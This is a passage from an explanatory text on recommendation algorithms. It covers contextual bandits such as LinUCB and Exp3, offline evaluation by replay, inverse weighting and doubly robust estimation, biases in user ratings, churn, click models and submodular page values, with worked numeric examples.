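|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | (1, 0) | 99 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Politics | (0, 1) | 24 | 4 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Mixed | (½, ½) | 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.34 |

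The mixed article gets an estimate halfway between the other two. Its bonus is smaller than the politics article's, even though readers have seen the politics article 24 times and have never seen the mixed one. If the platform had no data on politics, the mixed article's bonus would be 0.50, because half of its estimate would be a guess.

In this example, LinUCB never shows the mixed article while the other two are available. The mixed article's estimate is the average of theirs and its bonus is always below the average of theirs, so its score can't be the highest. This does no harm if the model is true, because an article whose click rate is halfway between two others can't be the best. But suppose readers love stories about politicians at football matches, so the mixed article's true click rate is 0.60 while the sport article's is 0.30. The platform then loses 0.30 in every round, and its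 data will never show that the model is wrong.

Li and colleagues tested two versions of LinUCB. In the first, every article has its own weights for the reader's six features. Clicks from one reader inform estimates for similar readers, but only for the same article, so the platform has to try each new article. The second version, called the hybrid model, adds 36 features that combine reader and article information, with weights shared across all articles. Only this version uses clicks on one article to inform estimates for another, as in the example.

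### What the test found

Li and colleagues imagined that the site would let each algorithm learn on a small part of its traffic and use the resulting estimates to serve the rest. The table below shows click rates for the rest, relative to random choice. In the last column, the algorithms could learn from only 1% of the data.

| Rule | All data | 1% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, no features | 1.596 | 1.234 |
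| UCB, no features | 1.594 | 1.354 |
| UCB, run separately for five groups of readers | 1.781 | 1.398 |
| LinUCB, separate weights | 1.795 | 1.382 |
| LinUCB, hybrid | 1.730 | 1.482 |

The 12.5% gain is the increase from 1.596 to 1.795. A rule that used hindsight to pick the most popular article overall would have reached only 1.615, so most of the gain came from showing different articles to different people. The linear model added little when data were plentiful, since running plain UCB separately in five groups of readers gained 11.6%. Li and colleagues expected this similarity because their features mostly describe which group a reader belongs to.

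Sharing information between articles helped most when data were scarce. With 1% of the data, the hybrid model beat epsilon-greedy by 20%, compared with 12% for separate weights. With all the data, the hybrid model did slightly worse than separate weights, perhaps because its shared weights were only approximately right.

### Replaying the log

The log contains a reader's response to only one article per visit, but a new rule will often choose a different one. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, describe a simple way to deal with this, called replay. It goes through the log one visit at a time:

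1. The new rule sees the reader's features and chooses an article.
2. If the log shows that the reader saw that article, replay counts the response and lets the rule learn from it.
3. If the reader saw a different article, replay skips the visit, and the rule learns nothing from it.

The third step matters for rules that learn, because a rule that also learned from the skipped visits would use information it could not have had on the live site.

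If each visit shows one of N articles chosen uniformly at random, the logged article matches the new rule's choice with probability 1/N, regardless of the reader, the article or the earlier history. The visits that replay keeps are therefore a fair sample of all visits. Li and colleagues prove that any sequence of events has the same probability under replay as with live readers, provided that visits are independent and readers' behaviour doesn't change over time.

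Replay depends on the old site having chosen which articles to show at random. Suppose half the readers are sports fans, who click on a sports article 40% of the time, and the rest click on it 10% of the time. A rule that shows the article to everyone has a click rate of 25%. But if the old site showed the article to 90% of fans and only 10% of other readers, fans account for 90% of the visits where it was shown. The replay estimate would then be 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 37%.

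The main drawback of replay is that it discards all but 1/N of the log, where N is the number of options in the pool. In a later Yahoo dataset with about 40 million visits and about 20 articles in the pool at any time, replay keeps about 2 million visits. With 10,000 options, it would keep only 4,000.

Real logs raise two smaller problems. The proof assumes that replay continues until it has found a chosen number of matches. If the log runs out first, the number of matches depends on chance and the estimate may be slightly biased. A single run can also be misleading if the rule's early luck decides its later choices, as with the greedy rule on the review site. Li and colleagues describe a rule that picks one of two options after the first visit and keeps it forever. If one option always gets a click and the other never does, every run gives a click rate of 0 or 1, although the expected rate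 is 0.5. The rules they tested on Yahoo's data gave much more stable results. Over 100 runs on random halves of a log, the standard deviation was about 2.4% of the mean for epsilon-greedy and less than 1.5% for UCB and LinUCB.

Li and colleagues also compared replay with live results. For a rule that didn't learn from the log, the replay and live click rates were very close on each of ten days. For three learning rules, they checked whether the daily ratio of the replay estimate to the live click rate was the same across rules. A line fitted to the ratios for one pair of rules had a slope of 1.02, and for a pair that included a more complicated personalised rule, the slope was 1.11. Li and colleagues conclude that replay compares rules reliably, and they attribute the differences to business rules and technical delays on the live site. But if the fitted line passes close to the origin, a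 slope of 1.11 means that replay inflated one rule's click rate by about 11% relative to the other's, nearly as much as LinUCB's measured gain.

### Dividing by the show probability

Few sites can afford to show options uniformly at random for long. If a site uses unequal probabilities but records them, inverse weighting corrects for the difference. Write $p_t(a)$ for the show probability of option a in round t. The estimate $\hat v_t(a)$ is the evaluation divided by $p_t(a)$ if the platform shows the option, and 0 if it doesn't. Its expected value is

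$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[\hat v_t(a)] &= p_t(a)\cdot\frac{v_t(a)}{p_t(a)} + \big(1-p_t(a)\big)\cdot 0\\
&= v_t(a).
\end{aligned}
$$

In the sports example, each click from a fan now has a weight of 1/0.9, and each click from another reader has a weight of 1/0.1. The expected estimate is ½ × 0.9 × 0.4/0.9 + ½ × 0.1 × 0.1/0.1 = 0.25, which is correct.

If the new rule also chooses at random, the weight is its probability of showing the option divided by the old rule's. If the old rule chose uniformly among N options and the new one always makes a definite choice, the weight is N for a matching round and 0 for any other. This is almost the same calculation as replay, which divides by the actual number of matches instead of the expected number. This form of inverse weighting suits a fixed rule. Evaluating a rule that learns as it goes still requires something like replay, because the rule's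 later choices depend on what it has already seen.

Inverse weighting also recovers an option's average value over time, which the empirical mean can't do when values change. Suppose restaurant C is worth 0.2 in the first half of a long period, when the platform shows it with probability 0.5, and 0.9 in the second half, when the platform shows it with probability 0.1. Most of C's evaluations come from the first half, so its empirical mean is about 0.32. The inverse-weighted average has an expected value of 0.55, which is C's true time average.

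The price is a higher variance. If an option is always worth v and its show probability is p, the variance of the estimate in one round is

$$v^2\,\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

The table shows this for an option that is always worth exactly 0.5.

| Show probability | Estimate when shown | Standard deviation per round | Standard error after 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.015 |
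| 0.01 | 50 | 5.0 | 0.050 |

If the platform shows the option with probability 0.01, the variance is 99 times as high as with probability 0.5. In 10,000 rounds, the platform would show the option about 100 times and get an evaluation of exactly 0.5 each time, but the estimate could easily be off by 0.05. The ordinary average of those evaluations would be exactly right here, because the option's value never changes.

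Analysts often cap the weights to reduce this noise. Jeunen, Rohde and Vasile (2019), in *On the Value of Bandit Feedback for Offline Recommender System Evaluation*, used a maximum weight of 15 in a simulation. For an option shown with probability 0.01, this cap cuts the variance by a factor of about 44. But it also lowers the expected estimate to 15% of the true value, so a new rule that relies on rarely shown options will look worse than it is.

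### Exp3: the same weighting while learning

A platform can also use inverse weighting to decide what to show next. Exp3 does this, and Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, developed it without any statistical assumptions about how values arise. The algorithm adds up each option's inverse-weighted estimates and gives higher show probabilities to options with higher totals. In the version in Durmann and Kleber (2026), in *Mean-Based Algorithms*, the probability of showing option a next is

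$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{e^{\eta \hat S_t(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\eta \hat S_t(b)}} + \frac{\varepsilon}{N},$$

where $\hat S_t(a)$ is the estimated total, η controls how strongly the algorithm favours high totals, and ε is the share of purely random exploration. Durmann and Kleber let η and ε fall over time.

Suppose a platform chooses between two restaurants, A and B, with η and ε both fixed at 0.1 for simplicity. In round 1, each has a show probability of 0.5. The platform shows A, which is worth 0.8, so A's total becomes 1.6 and its show probability rises to 0.536. In round 2, the platform shows B, which is worth 0.5, so B's total becomes 0.5/0.464, or about 1.08, and A's show probability falls to 0.512. B gets extra credit because the platform was less likely to show it.

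This is why an option doesn't fall behind just because the platform rarely shows it. With three restaurants and the same ε, C appears in at least one round in 30 on average. If C improves to 0.9, its estimated total grows by an average of 0.9 per round, as if the platform showed it every time. C may still take a long time to overtake a restaurant with a large lead.

Exp3's expected regret is at most of order √(NT ln N), whatever the sequence of values. UCB1 has no such guarantee when values change, but its logarithmic regret is much better when they don't. Exp3's log is also more useful, because the probability of showing each option is known in every round and is never zero.

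### Adding a model

Instead of weighting, an analyst can fit a model that predicts how each reader would respond to each option, and then average the predictions for the new rule's choices. This gives steadier estimates, but any error in the model goes straight into the result. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combine the two approaches. Their estimator starts with the model's prediction for the option that the new rule would choose. If the log shows that option, the estimator adds the prediction error divided by the show probability:

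$$\text{prediction} + \frac{\text{evaluation} - \text{prediction}}{\text{show probability}}.$$

Suppose an option is always worth 0.5, the model predicts 0.45, and the platform shows the option with probability 0.01. The estimate is 0.45 in the 99% of rounds when the option isn't shown and 0.45 + 0.05/0.01 = 5.45 in the rest, which averages to 0.5. The standard deviation is about 0.5 per round, a tenth of that from inverse weighting alone.

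The method is called doubly robust because it is unbiased if either the model or the show probabilities are right. If both are wrong, the two errors multiply. Suppose the true value is 0.50, and the log records a show probability of 0.0125 when the correct figure is 0.01. On average, inverse weighting gives an estimate of 0.40, the model gives 0.45, and the doubly robust method gives 0.49.

Dudík and colleagues tested this on nine classification datasets, revealing the result for only one randomly chosen label per example. The model-based estimates of a classifier's error rate were off by 0.06 to 0.28, while the other two methods had almost no bias. The doubly robust estimates were more accurate than inverse weighting on most of the datasets. In a second test, estimating the average number of visits to an internet portal, the doubly robust method reduced the typical error by 13.6% on average.

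The gain is smaller for clicks than in the example with a constant value. Even a perfect model can't predict whether a particular reader will click, and dividing by the show probability magnifies this randomness too. With a click rate of 5% and a show probability of 0.01, the variance per round is about 5.0 for inverse weighting and 4.75 for a doubly robust estimate with a perfect model.

A later paper, *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015), extends the method to rules that learn. It combines doubly robust estimates with a form of replay that keeps more of the log but introduces a small bias that the analyst can control.

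### Options the old rule never showed

All these methods fail for an option that had zero probability of being shown. Inverse weighting counts such an option as worth nothing because it never appears in the log. If a new rule shows such options 30% of the time and everything it shows is worth 0.5, the estimate will be 0.35 instead of 0.5, however long the log is.

The doubly robust method uses the model's prediction for these options, but the log contains no outcomes to check and correct it against. The estimate is therefore only as good as the model, as with LinUCB and the mixed article. Without a model, the analyst has no estimate, as with restaurant D.

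*From Intervention to Domain Transportation* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2022) reports that many real recommenders show each item with a probability of either zero or one, as UCB1 does in every round. Researchers are still working on such logs, as in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026), but any solution has to get its information about unshown options from somewhere else. The safest remedy is to ensure in advance that every option a future rule might choose has at least a small probability of being shown.

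### Users and options of unknown types

LinUCB needs features, but many recommenders instead infer similarities from users' responses. They may recommend what similar users liked, or options similar to those the user already liked.

*Optimal Sequential Recommendations* (Karzand and Bresler, 2025) works out how well any such method can do. In its model, every user and every option belongs to a hidden type. Users of the same type like the same options, and each user likes either all or none of the options of a given type. In each round, the platform recommends one option to each user, who says whether they like it. The platform can't recommend the same option to a user twice, so it has to keep learning about new ones. Regret is the expected number of disliked recommendations per user.

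The platform can learn about types by comparing options or by comparing users. It can compare two options by showing both to the same group of users and checking whether their responses agree, which may take only two rounds because many users can respond at once. Comparing two users means giving them the same options, which takes more rounds because each user rates only one option at a time. The number of options needed to compare users grows with the logarithm of the number of user types.

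*Regret Bounds and Regimes of Optimality for User-User and Item-Item Collaborative Filtering* (Bresler and Karzand, 2017) gave near-optimal methods for cases where only users or only options fall into types. The 2025 paper covers the case where both do. It proves a lower bound on regret for every algorithm and gives an algorithm whose regret matches that bound up to logarithmic factors.

The best strategy depends on how long the platform will run. At first, it is best to compare either users or options, whichever gives useful recommendations sooner. Later, doing both can work better, because one user's response to one option then provides information about every user of that type and every option of that type.

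With 2,500 user types and 10 million option types, the platform has 25 billion combinations to learn about. Testing each combination once would take 2,500 recommendations for each of its 10 million users. If each user will receive only 1,000, the platform does better to learn about some option types and ignore the rest. A user who likes one type can receive many different options of that type.

These results depend on strong assumptions. They assume that responses contain no noise, although Karzand and Bresler say adding it would be straightforward. More importantly, they assume that an independent coin toss determines whether each user type likes each option type. In practice, someone who likes one kind of crime novel probably likes others, so a real platform may be able to learn faster than the theorem suggests.

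### How platforms use logs today

Companies generally use logs to narrow down the candidates before a live test, which can take weeks and need millions of users to detect a small effect. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) describes this as a funnel in which offline estimates leave only a few candidates to test on live users. The paper proposes using a language model in place of users at the first stage, but not in place of the live test.

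Academic researchers rarely have access to live users. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) finds that offline evaluation has become the dominant method in research. Many of these tests hide part of a user's history and check whether a recommender can predict it, but they don't measure whether the user would respond to a recommendation. In a simulation by Jeunen and colleagues, such a test ranked six recommenders very differently from a simulated live test. Clipped inverse weighting gave the right order when they ranked the systems by the upper end of each confidence interval, although its estimate for a random recommender was poor because there was too little data.

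Logs that record how likely each recommendation was to be shown are hard to find. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that researchers often create artificial logs from classification datasets, as Dudík and colleagues did.

Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) study how a platform should collect its logs in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*. They prove that showing options uniformly at random gives the best worst-case guarantee if the platform knows neither which rule it will evaluate nor how users will respond. But a platform usually knows something about both, and uniform showing then wastes most of the data. In one of their simulations with 10,000 options, the rule under evaluation chose among the ten best. A log of 1,000 showings of the ten options that looked best gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 uniform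 showings.

If the platform knows the new rule and the click rates, the best probability of showing each option while collecting data is proportional to the new rule's probability times the square root of the click rate. Suppose the new rule will show two options equally often, with click rates of 4% and 1%. The platform should then show the first twice as often as the second while it collects data. Its click rate will be 3%, compared with 2.5% under the new rule, and its estimate of the new rule's click rate will be slightly more accurate than if it had run that rule. In practice the platform has only rough estimates of the click rates, and Douglas and colleagues recommend favouring options that look good without concentrating on them too heavily. A log that concentrates too heavily on current favourites leaves out options that a later rule may show.

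Live A/B tests are still the standard for the final decision, but methods developed for logs can improve them. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) uses such methods to get more precise results from the same live traffic. Konishi (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, finds that an ordinary A/B test can pick the wrong algorithm more often than an offline comparison does. An A/B test measures the two algorithms on different users, so their errors are independent. An offline comparison uses the same log for both, so an unusual group of users tends to push both estimates in the same direction. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.01, the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.014 when the errors are independent, but only about 0.0045 when their correlation is 0.9. Each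 offline estimate is usually much noisier than an A/B estimate, so the offline comparison is more accurate only if the correlation is high enough to make up for the extra noise.

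## Ratings from users who choose among the shown options

On most platforms, users can rate an option only after choosing it from those the platform shows. Each rating therefore comes from someone who preferred that option to the others on the page.

Suppose half of a platform's users value a niche film at 4 stars and the other half value it at 2, while everyone values a mainstream film at 3.6. If the page shows both, only the fans choose the niche film, so its average rating is 4, although its average value across all users is 3. If the platform relies on these ratings and shows everyone only the niche film, users get 3 stars on average, instead of the 3.6 they would get from the mainstream film alone. Showing both films gives them 3.8 on average, because each user can choose the one they prefer.

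Collecting more ratings from the same page doesn't help. After a million ratings the niche film's average is still 4, and UCB1's bonus for it has almost disappeared. Weighting each rating by the inverse of the probability that the film was shown changes nothing either, because the platform showed both films every time.

The platform may discover its mistake once it shows only the niche film, if everyone watches and rates it. After 900 ratings from fans, another 600 from users in general would bring the average down to 3.6. But if people who don't like the look of the film close the page, only fans keep rating it and the average stays at 4.

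### Who chooses and who rates

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) distinguishes exposure bias, which arises because users can respond only to what the platform shows them, from selection bias, which arises because users decide what to try or rate. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) describes two sources of selection in reviews. People who expect to like a product are more likely to buy it, and people with moderate experiences are less likely to write about it. The film example has only the first source, since everyone who watches a film also rates it.

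Platforms often respond by asking more users for reviews. In October 2019, Steam, a large store for PC games, started asking players to review a game after roughly three hours of play. *Ask More, Hear Less* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 21.6 million reviews of 315 games, comparing those written just before and just after the three-hour mark. With the prompt, there were 4.25 times as many reviews just after the mark as just before it, and the jump in the share of positive reviews at the mark grew by 6.6 percentage points.

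The prompt appears only after three hours of play, so it reaches players who would otherwise have said nothing but misses those who quit earlier. Ratings also became slower to reflect changes in a game. Chen and colleagues used reviews from the first two hours of play as an early signal. Before the prompt, 73% of a month's movement in these reviews also appeared in reviews just above the three-hour mark, compared with only 18% afterwards. Just below the mark, the figure fell much less, from 81% to 64%. The increase in reviews largely made up for each review's weaker response, so Chen and colleagues recommend that platforms recalibrate their rating labels after introducing a prompt.

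### When plain averages mislead

Schmit and Riquelme (2017), in *Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems*, model users who combine a public score with their own taste. The value of option i to a user is

$$V_i = Q_i + \theta_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $Q_i$ is the option's quality, $\theta_i$ is the user's private taste for it and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. The platform publishes a score $s_i$, and the user chooses the option with the highest $s_i + \theta_i$. Different users can have different best options, so regret compares each choice with the best option for that user.

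In the film example, the niche film has a quality of 3 and a taste term of +1 for fans and −1 for everyone else. Its published score of 4 already includes the fans' enthusiasm, and each user adds their own taste to it. The non-fans still choose correctly, since they expect 4 − 1 = 3 stars, which is less than the mainstream film's 3.6. But someone who likes the niche film only slightly more than average might value it at 3.2. That user expects 4.2 stars, chooses it over the mainstream film, and loses 0.4.

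The bias can also reverse the order of two options. Suppose there are 100 options, and each user has a 2% chance of a special liking for each one, worth an extra 1. About 13% of users have no special liking, and they choose whatever has the highest score. Many people who choose the top option therefore don't especially like it, and special liking adds only about 0.13 to its average. People choose any other option only if they have a special liking for it, which adds 1. If the best option has a quality of 0.9 and the next best 0.2, their averages tend towards 1.03 and 1.20 while the best one is on top, so it can't stay there.

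Schmit and Riquelme prove that regret then grows linearly. With these numbers, the result holds whenever the two best options differ in quality by less than about 0.86. It also holds for scores based on UCB and Thompson sampling, because those scores approach the empirical mean as ratings accumulate.

### Asking how an option compared with expectations

The remedy that Schmit and Riquelme propose is to change the question. Instead of asking how good the option was, the platform asks how it compared with what the user expected. The user expected $s_i + \theta_i$, so the answer is

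$$V_i - (s_i + \theta_i) = Q_i - s_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

When users report how a film compared with their expectations, their personal taste cancels out because it shifts the expectation and the experience equally. The platform adds the reported difference to the score it published and gets an unbiased estimate of quality. For example, a fan who sees a score of 4 for a niche film expects 5 stars, finds it worth 4 and reports a disappointment of 1. The platform calculates 4 − 1 = 3, which is the correct mean over all users, although only fans have watched the film.

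This method works without any assumptions about how tastes vary, but users have to know their own taste, take the published score at face value and report the difference honestly. Schmit and Riquelme didn't test the question on real people, and the method can't correct data such as clicks or viewing time. A platform could instead assign options to users at random, which removes the selection but is rarely possible with hotels or restaurants.

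### When differing tastes provide exploration

An option can get too few ratings even when the ratings are unbiased. On the review site where everyone followed the averages, customers had the same tastes, and a restaurant with poor early ratings could lose all its customers. When tastes differ enough, some people try the restaurant anyway.

Suppose qualities and scores lie between 0 and 1. A user whose special liking for one option is worth more than 1, and who has no special liking for any other, will choose that option whatever the scores are. If a user has a 10% chance of liking each option this much and a 90% chance of having no special liking for it, independently of the others, then with two options at least 9% of users choose each one regardless of its score. Schmit and Riquelme prove that under this kind of condition regret is at most of order log T, even if the platform does not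 deliberately explore.

A rough calculation suggests why regret grows so slowly. If the scores are off by a small amount e, only users within about e of indifference can be led to choose the wrong option, and each loses at most about e. When tastes vary smoothly, the average loss per user is of order e². The error e shrinks like 1/√t as ratings arrive, so the loss in round t is of order 1/t, and over T rounds these losses add up to about log T.

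The guarantee weakens quickly with more options. With 50 options and the same tastes, the minimum share of users who choose a given option falls to about one in 1,700. Performance was much better in Schmit and Riquelme's simulations, which used 50 options, 5,000 users and four distributions of taste. Plain averages led to linear regret in all four cases, while unbiased ratings did far better.

In one simulation, a platform had to infer the tastes of 2,000 users for 500 options. The model that learned from randomly assigned options did best. A model fitted to ratings collected under perfect recommendations did barely better than making no recommendations, even when the ratings were made unbiased by removing users' private tastes. Perfect recommendations lead people to choose mostly options that suit them, so the data contain little about the options that don't.

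In this model, users also choose from the whole catalogue. When a page shows only a few options, differing tastes can lead to ratings for each option shown, but not for those left off. The platform still has to decide when to show users a new option. Schmit and Riquelme suggest making options with few ratings easier to choose, and give Netflix's "Recently Added" selection as an example.

### Ratings that follow earlier ratings

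People may also change their ratings to match other people's. *Bandit Learning with Biased Human Feedback* (Tang and Ho, 2019) cites an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues in which a forum post was more likely to receive upvotes if the platform had added one just after publication. In Tang and Ho's own model, the platform chooses the option. A user has a good experience with probability θ, but the probability of a positive rating also depends on earlier ratings.

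Low regret remains possible if only the average of earlier ratings influences users, and not the number of ratings. Suppose the probability of a positive rating is

$$0.5\,\theta + 0.4\,\rho + 0.1,$$

where ρ is the current share of positive ratings. For a restaurant with θ = 0.6, the share settles where it equals this probability, at about 0.67. If the platform knows the formula, it can solve for θ and recover the correct value of 0.6.

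Tang and Ho build a UCB-type algorithm on this idea. They assume the platform knows, perhaps from experiments, how the average rating affects users' ratings, and that raising the average by some amount raises the chance of a positive rating by less than that amount. Regret then grows no faster than a power of log T. But strong herding slows learning. If users give their own experience a weight of 0.2 and the existing average a weight of 0.8, the average still approaches the truth, but halving its error takes about 32 times as many ratings, rather than the usual four times as many.

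The result is very different if people also give more weight to a longer history. Suppose each user treats their own experience as equivalent to m ratings, so that after n earlier ratings the probability of a positive one is

$$\frac{m\theta + n\rho}{m+n}.$$

With m = 10, a user's own experience has a weight of only 1% after 990 ratings. Early ratings influence all the later ones, and the average settles at a value that depends on chance. Tang and Ho show that this value follows a Beta distribution with parameters mθ and m(1 − θ). If two restaurants have θ = 0.6 and 0.5, the worse one therefore has a 32% chance of ending up with the higher average, however many ratings both receive.

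Using the full sequence of ratings instead of their average doesn't solve the problem. The information that the nth rating adds about θ shrinks like 1/n², so even infinitely many ratings contain only a finite amount of information about θ. Tang and Ho use this to show that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in this case.

The platform can avoid this by hiding earlier ratings from some users. In Tang and Ho's example, the first $T^\alpha$ of $T$ users see no history, for some α below 1, and the platform uses their ratings to choose the option it shows everyone afterwards. With a million users and α = 2/3, it hides the history from 10,000 people, or 1%. This policy makes regret sublinear if people who see no earlier ratings report their experience accurately. Hiding some reviews also encouraged exploration on the review site, so a platform might get both benefits from the same policy.

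### Users who leave after poor recommendations

Exploration is riskier if a poor recommendation can drive someone away. Bastani, Harsha and colleagues, in *Learning Personalized Product Recommendations with Customer Disengagement*, looked for this effect in seven email campaigns from an airline to its loyalty customers. Everyone received the same suggested destinations, which suited some people and not others. The researchers used the first five campaigns to estimate what each of 130,510 customers liked, then examined clicks in the seventh.

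Customers were more likely to click in the seventh campaign if the sixth had suited them, even after controlling for how well the seventh suited them. The sixth campaign's fit had about three times the estimated effect of the seventh's. Bastani and colleagues call this evidence suggestive because the data are observational. Also, a customer who ignores an email may not have left for good.

In one model, the platform already knows its products well and is learning one new customer's tastes. Whenever a recommendation falls below the customer's tolerance, the customer leaves with probability p and brings no further value. Suppose half of new customers tolerate only product A, the other half tolerate only product B, and p is 0.2. Whichever product the platform recommends first, 10% of new customers leave immediately. The platform loses all the value they would have brought, so no algorithm can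 achieve sublinear regret for every customer.

Standard bandit algorithms do even worse because they keep recommending options that look poor. If p is 0.1, a customer has about a 0.5% chance of staying through 50 unacceptable recommendations. Bastani and colleagues prove that for some product ranges, algorithms such as UCB and Thompson sampling eventually lose every customer. The greedy rule can fail in the same way because noisy feedback sometimes makes an unsuitable product look best.

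Their solution is to limit exploration from the start to a set of fairly similar products that most customers are likely to tolerate, and to run an ordinary bandit algorithm within that set. This keeps a positive share of customers but serves people with unusual tastes less well. The niche film might never be included, so the platform wouldn't find out which new users are fans.

Bastani and colleagues tested the approach in simulations based on MovieLens film ratings, with 200 films and up to 100 recommendations per user. Restricting the set made no real difference when p was 1%. Users stayed 1.8 times as long as under the standard algorithms when p was 10%, and 2.3 times as long when p was 100%. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) also studies a platform that knows the population's preferences but not a new user's type. In its model, the best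 policy stops exploring after a finite number of recommendations.

These results are a strong reason not to test many doubtful options on one person to learn that person's taste. They apply less to exploration that benefits other users. Suppose a restaurant platform loses 0.1 each time it shows the worse of two restaurants, and each such showing also has a 1% chance of driving away a customer who would have made 50 more visits worth 0.6 each. The risk of departure adds an expected loss of 0.3 per showing, which raises the total from 0.1 to 0.4. If UCB1 shows the worse restaurant 2,500 times in a million rounds, the total loss is then about 1,000 instead of 250. The platform should explore more carefully, but its loss still grows only logarithmically because what it learns helps every later customer. The impossibility result for individual customers also no longer holds if customers who leave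 come back soon enough.

### What a missing click means

With clicks, the platform often can't tell whether a user rejected an option or never looked at it. To interpret a missing click, it needs a model of how people read the page.

The cascade model assumes that users read from the top and stop at the first option that attracts them, which they click. So a click in slot two means that the user rejected slot one and didn't see slot three, and no click means that the user saw and rejected everything. *Cascading Bandits* (Kveton et al., 2015) adapts UCB1 to this model by counting only the showings that a user examined. Suppose an option is in slot three, below two others that attract 30% and 20% of users. Users examine it in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of showings. If it receives 14 clicks in 100 showings, its estimated appeal is 14/56 = 0.25, rather than the 0.14 that results from counting every showing.

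Regret in the cascade model depends on whether the user clicks on anything, so the order of the options does not affect it, but order does affect how much the platform learns. Suppose three options have appeals of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Users examine 1.72 options on average when the best is first and 2.62 when the order is reversed, with a 71% chance of a click either way. An algorithm could therefore learn faster by putting its best option last, though few real platforms would want to do that.

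Kveton and colleagues prove that regret still grows logarithmically, as with UCB1. Their algorithms also did well in experiments where the model's assumptions did not hold. However, the model allows at most one click per page, which suits someone searching for one particular thing better than someone browsing.

*Multiple-Play Bandits in the Position-Based Model* (Lagrée, Vernade and Cappé, 2016) studies a model designed for browsing. Each slot has a fixed probability that the user looks at it, whatever is on the rest of the page. The click probability is this number multiplied by the option's appeal, which is the probability of a click once the user has looked. If users look at a slot 30% of the time, 100 showings there give about 30 chances of a click. An option with 12 clicks then has an estimated appeal of 12/30 = 0.4, rather than 12/100 = 0.12.

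The two models treat the same click differently. Suppose a user clicks only in slot two, and the examination rates for the three slots are 100%, 60% and 30%.

| Slot | Response | Added to the count in the cascade model | Added to the count in the position model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No click | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Click | 1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | No click | 0 | 0.3 |

In the position model, the platform can combine an option's results from different slots by dividing its total clicks by its total count. If the option with 12 clicks also gets 18 clicks in 50 showings in slot one, its estimate becomes (12 + 18)/(30 + 50) = 0.375. Lagrée and colleagues prefer this to dividing each click by its slot's examination rate, because a single click in a slot that users examine 1% of the time would then count as 100.

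Not knowing which showings users examined makes the estimate less precise. For the 12 clicks in 100 showings, the standard error is about 0.11, compared with 0.09 if the platform could identify the 30 showings that users examined. The estimate also depends on the assumed examination rate. If the true rate is 20%, the appeal is 0.6.

Platforms can estimate how often people look at each slot by comparing past data on the same option in different slots. *Sequential ranking under random semi-bandit feedback* (Vahabi, Lagrée and colleagues, 2016) did this with about 150 million log entries from a search engine, using only ads that had appeared at least 1,000 times in each of three slots. These comparisons show only how often people look at one slot relative to another, so the paper set the rate for the top slot to 100%. If the true rate is lower, every option's estimated appeal is too low by the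 same factor, but the order of the options doesn't change.

The choice of slot also matters for exploration, because a doubtful option gets more attention near the top but pushes better ones down the page. Lagrée and colleagues show that if the good options are almost equally appealing, the top slot is the best place to test a doubtful one, since moving the others down does little harm. If the doubtful option is almost as good as the last one on the page, the bottom slot is best.

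Even a perfect click model estimates only how often people choose an option after seeing it. *Online Learning to Rank in Stochastic Click Models* (2017) points out that more clicks don't necessarily mean more satisfied users. A film with a misleading poster could have high appeal and still disappoint almost everyone who watches it.

### One number for the whole page

A platform may receive only one number for a page, such as the amount a customer spent or how satisfied they were overall. The film example shows why the platform can't always split this number into a separate value for each option. The niche film alone is worth 3, the mainstream film alone is worth 3.6, and both together are worth 3.8. The niche film therefore adds 3 to an empty page but only 0.2 to a page that already has the mainstream film.

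Values with these diminishing returns are called submodular. An option adds no more value to a page than it would to the same page with some options removed. A value is also monotone if adding an option never lowers it.

The number of possible pages makes learning difficult. With 100 options, there are about 75 million possible pages of five. Finding the best page can be impractical even when the platform knows the value of every page. Researchers therefore usually compare an efficient algorithm's result with 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the value of the best fixed page.

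Nikolaou and Terzi (2026), in *Efficient Online Submodular Maximization with Bandit Feedback*, present the first efficient algorithm whose regret against this benchmark grows like √T for every monotone submodular value. Earlier algorithms for this general case had regret of order $T^{2/3}$. Leaving out the other factors, that is 10,000 after a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for √T. For pages of up to K out of N options, the new bound is of order

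$$K\sqrt{NT\log(N/K)}.$$

It holds even if the value of each page changes arbitrarily from round to round, as long as the changes don't depend on the algorithm's random choices.

The algorithm keeps a probability for each option, much as Exp3 does. In each round, it draws up to K options at random and shows them, leaving out any repeats. It then updates the probabilities using the page's value, with a larger adjustment for options it was unlikely to draw. It usually makes K draws, but sometimes it makes fewer to learn what options contribute to smaller pages. With K = 5, it makes fewer draws in about 4% of rounds.

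The guarantee can be weak. If the page with both films is the best available, 63% of its value is about 2.4 stars, less than the platform would get by showing everyone the niche film alone. The constants in the proof are also large. With values between 0 and 1 and pages showing five of 100 options, the bound after a million rounds is still higher than the largest possible regret against this benchmark.

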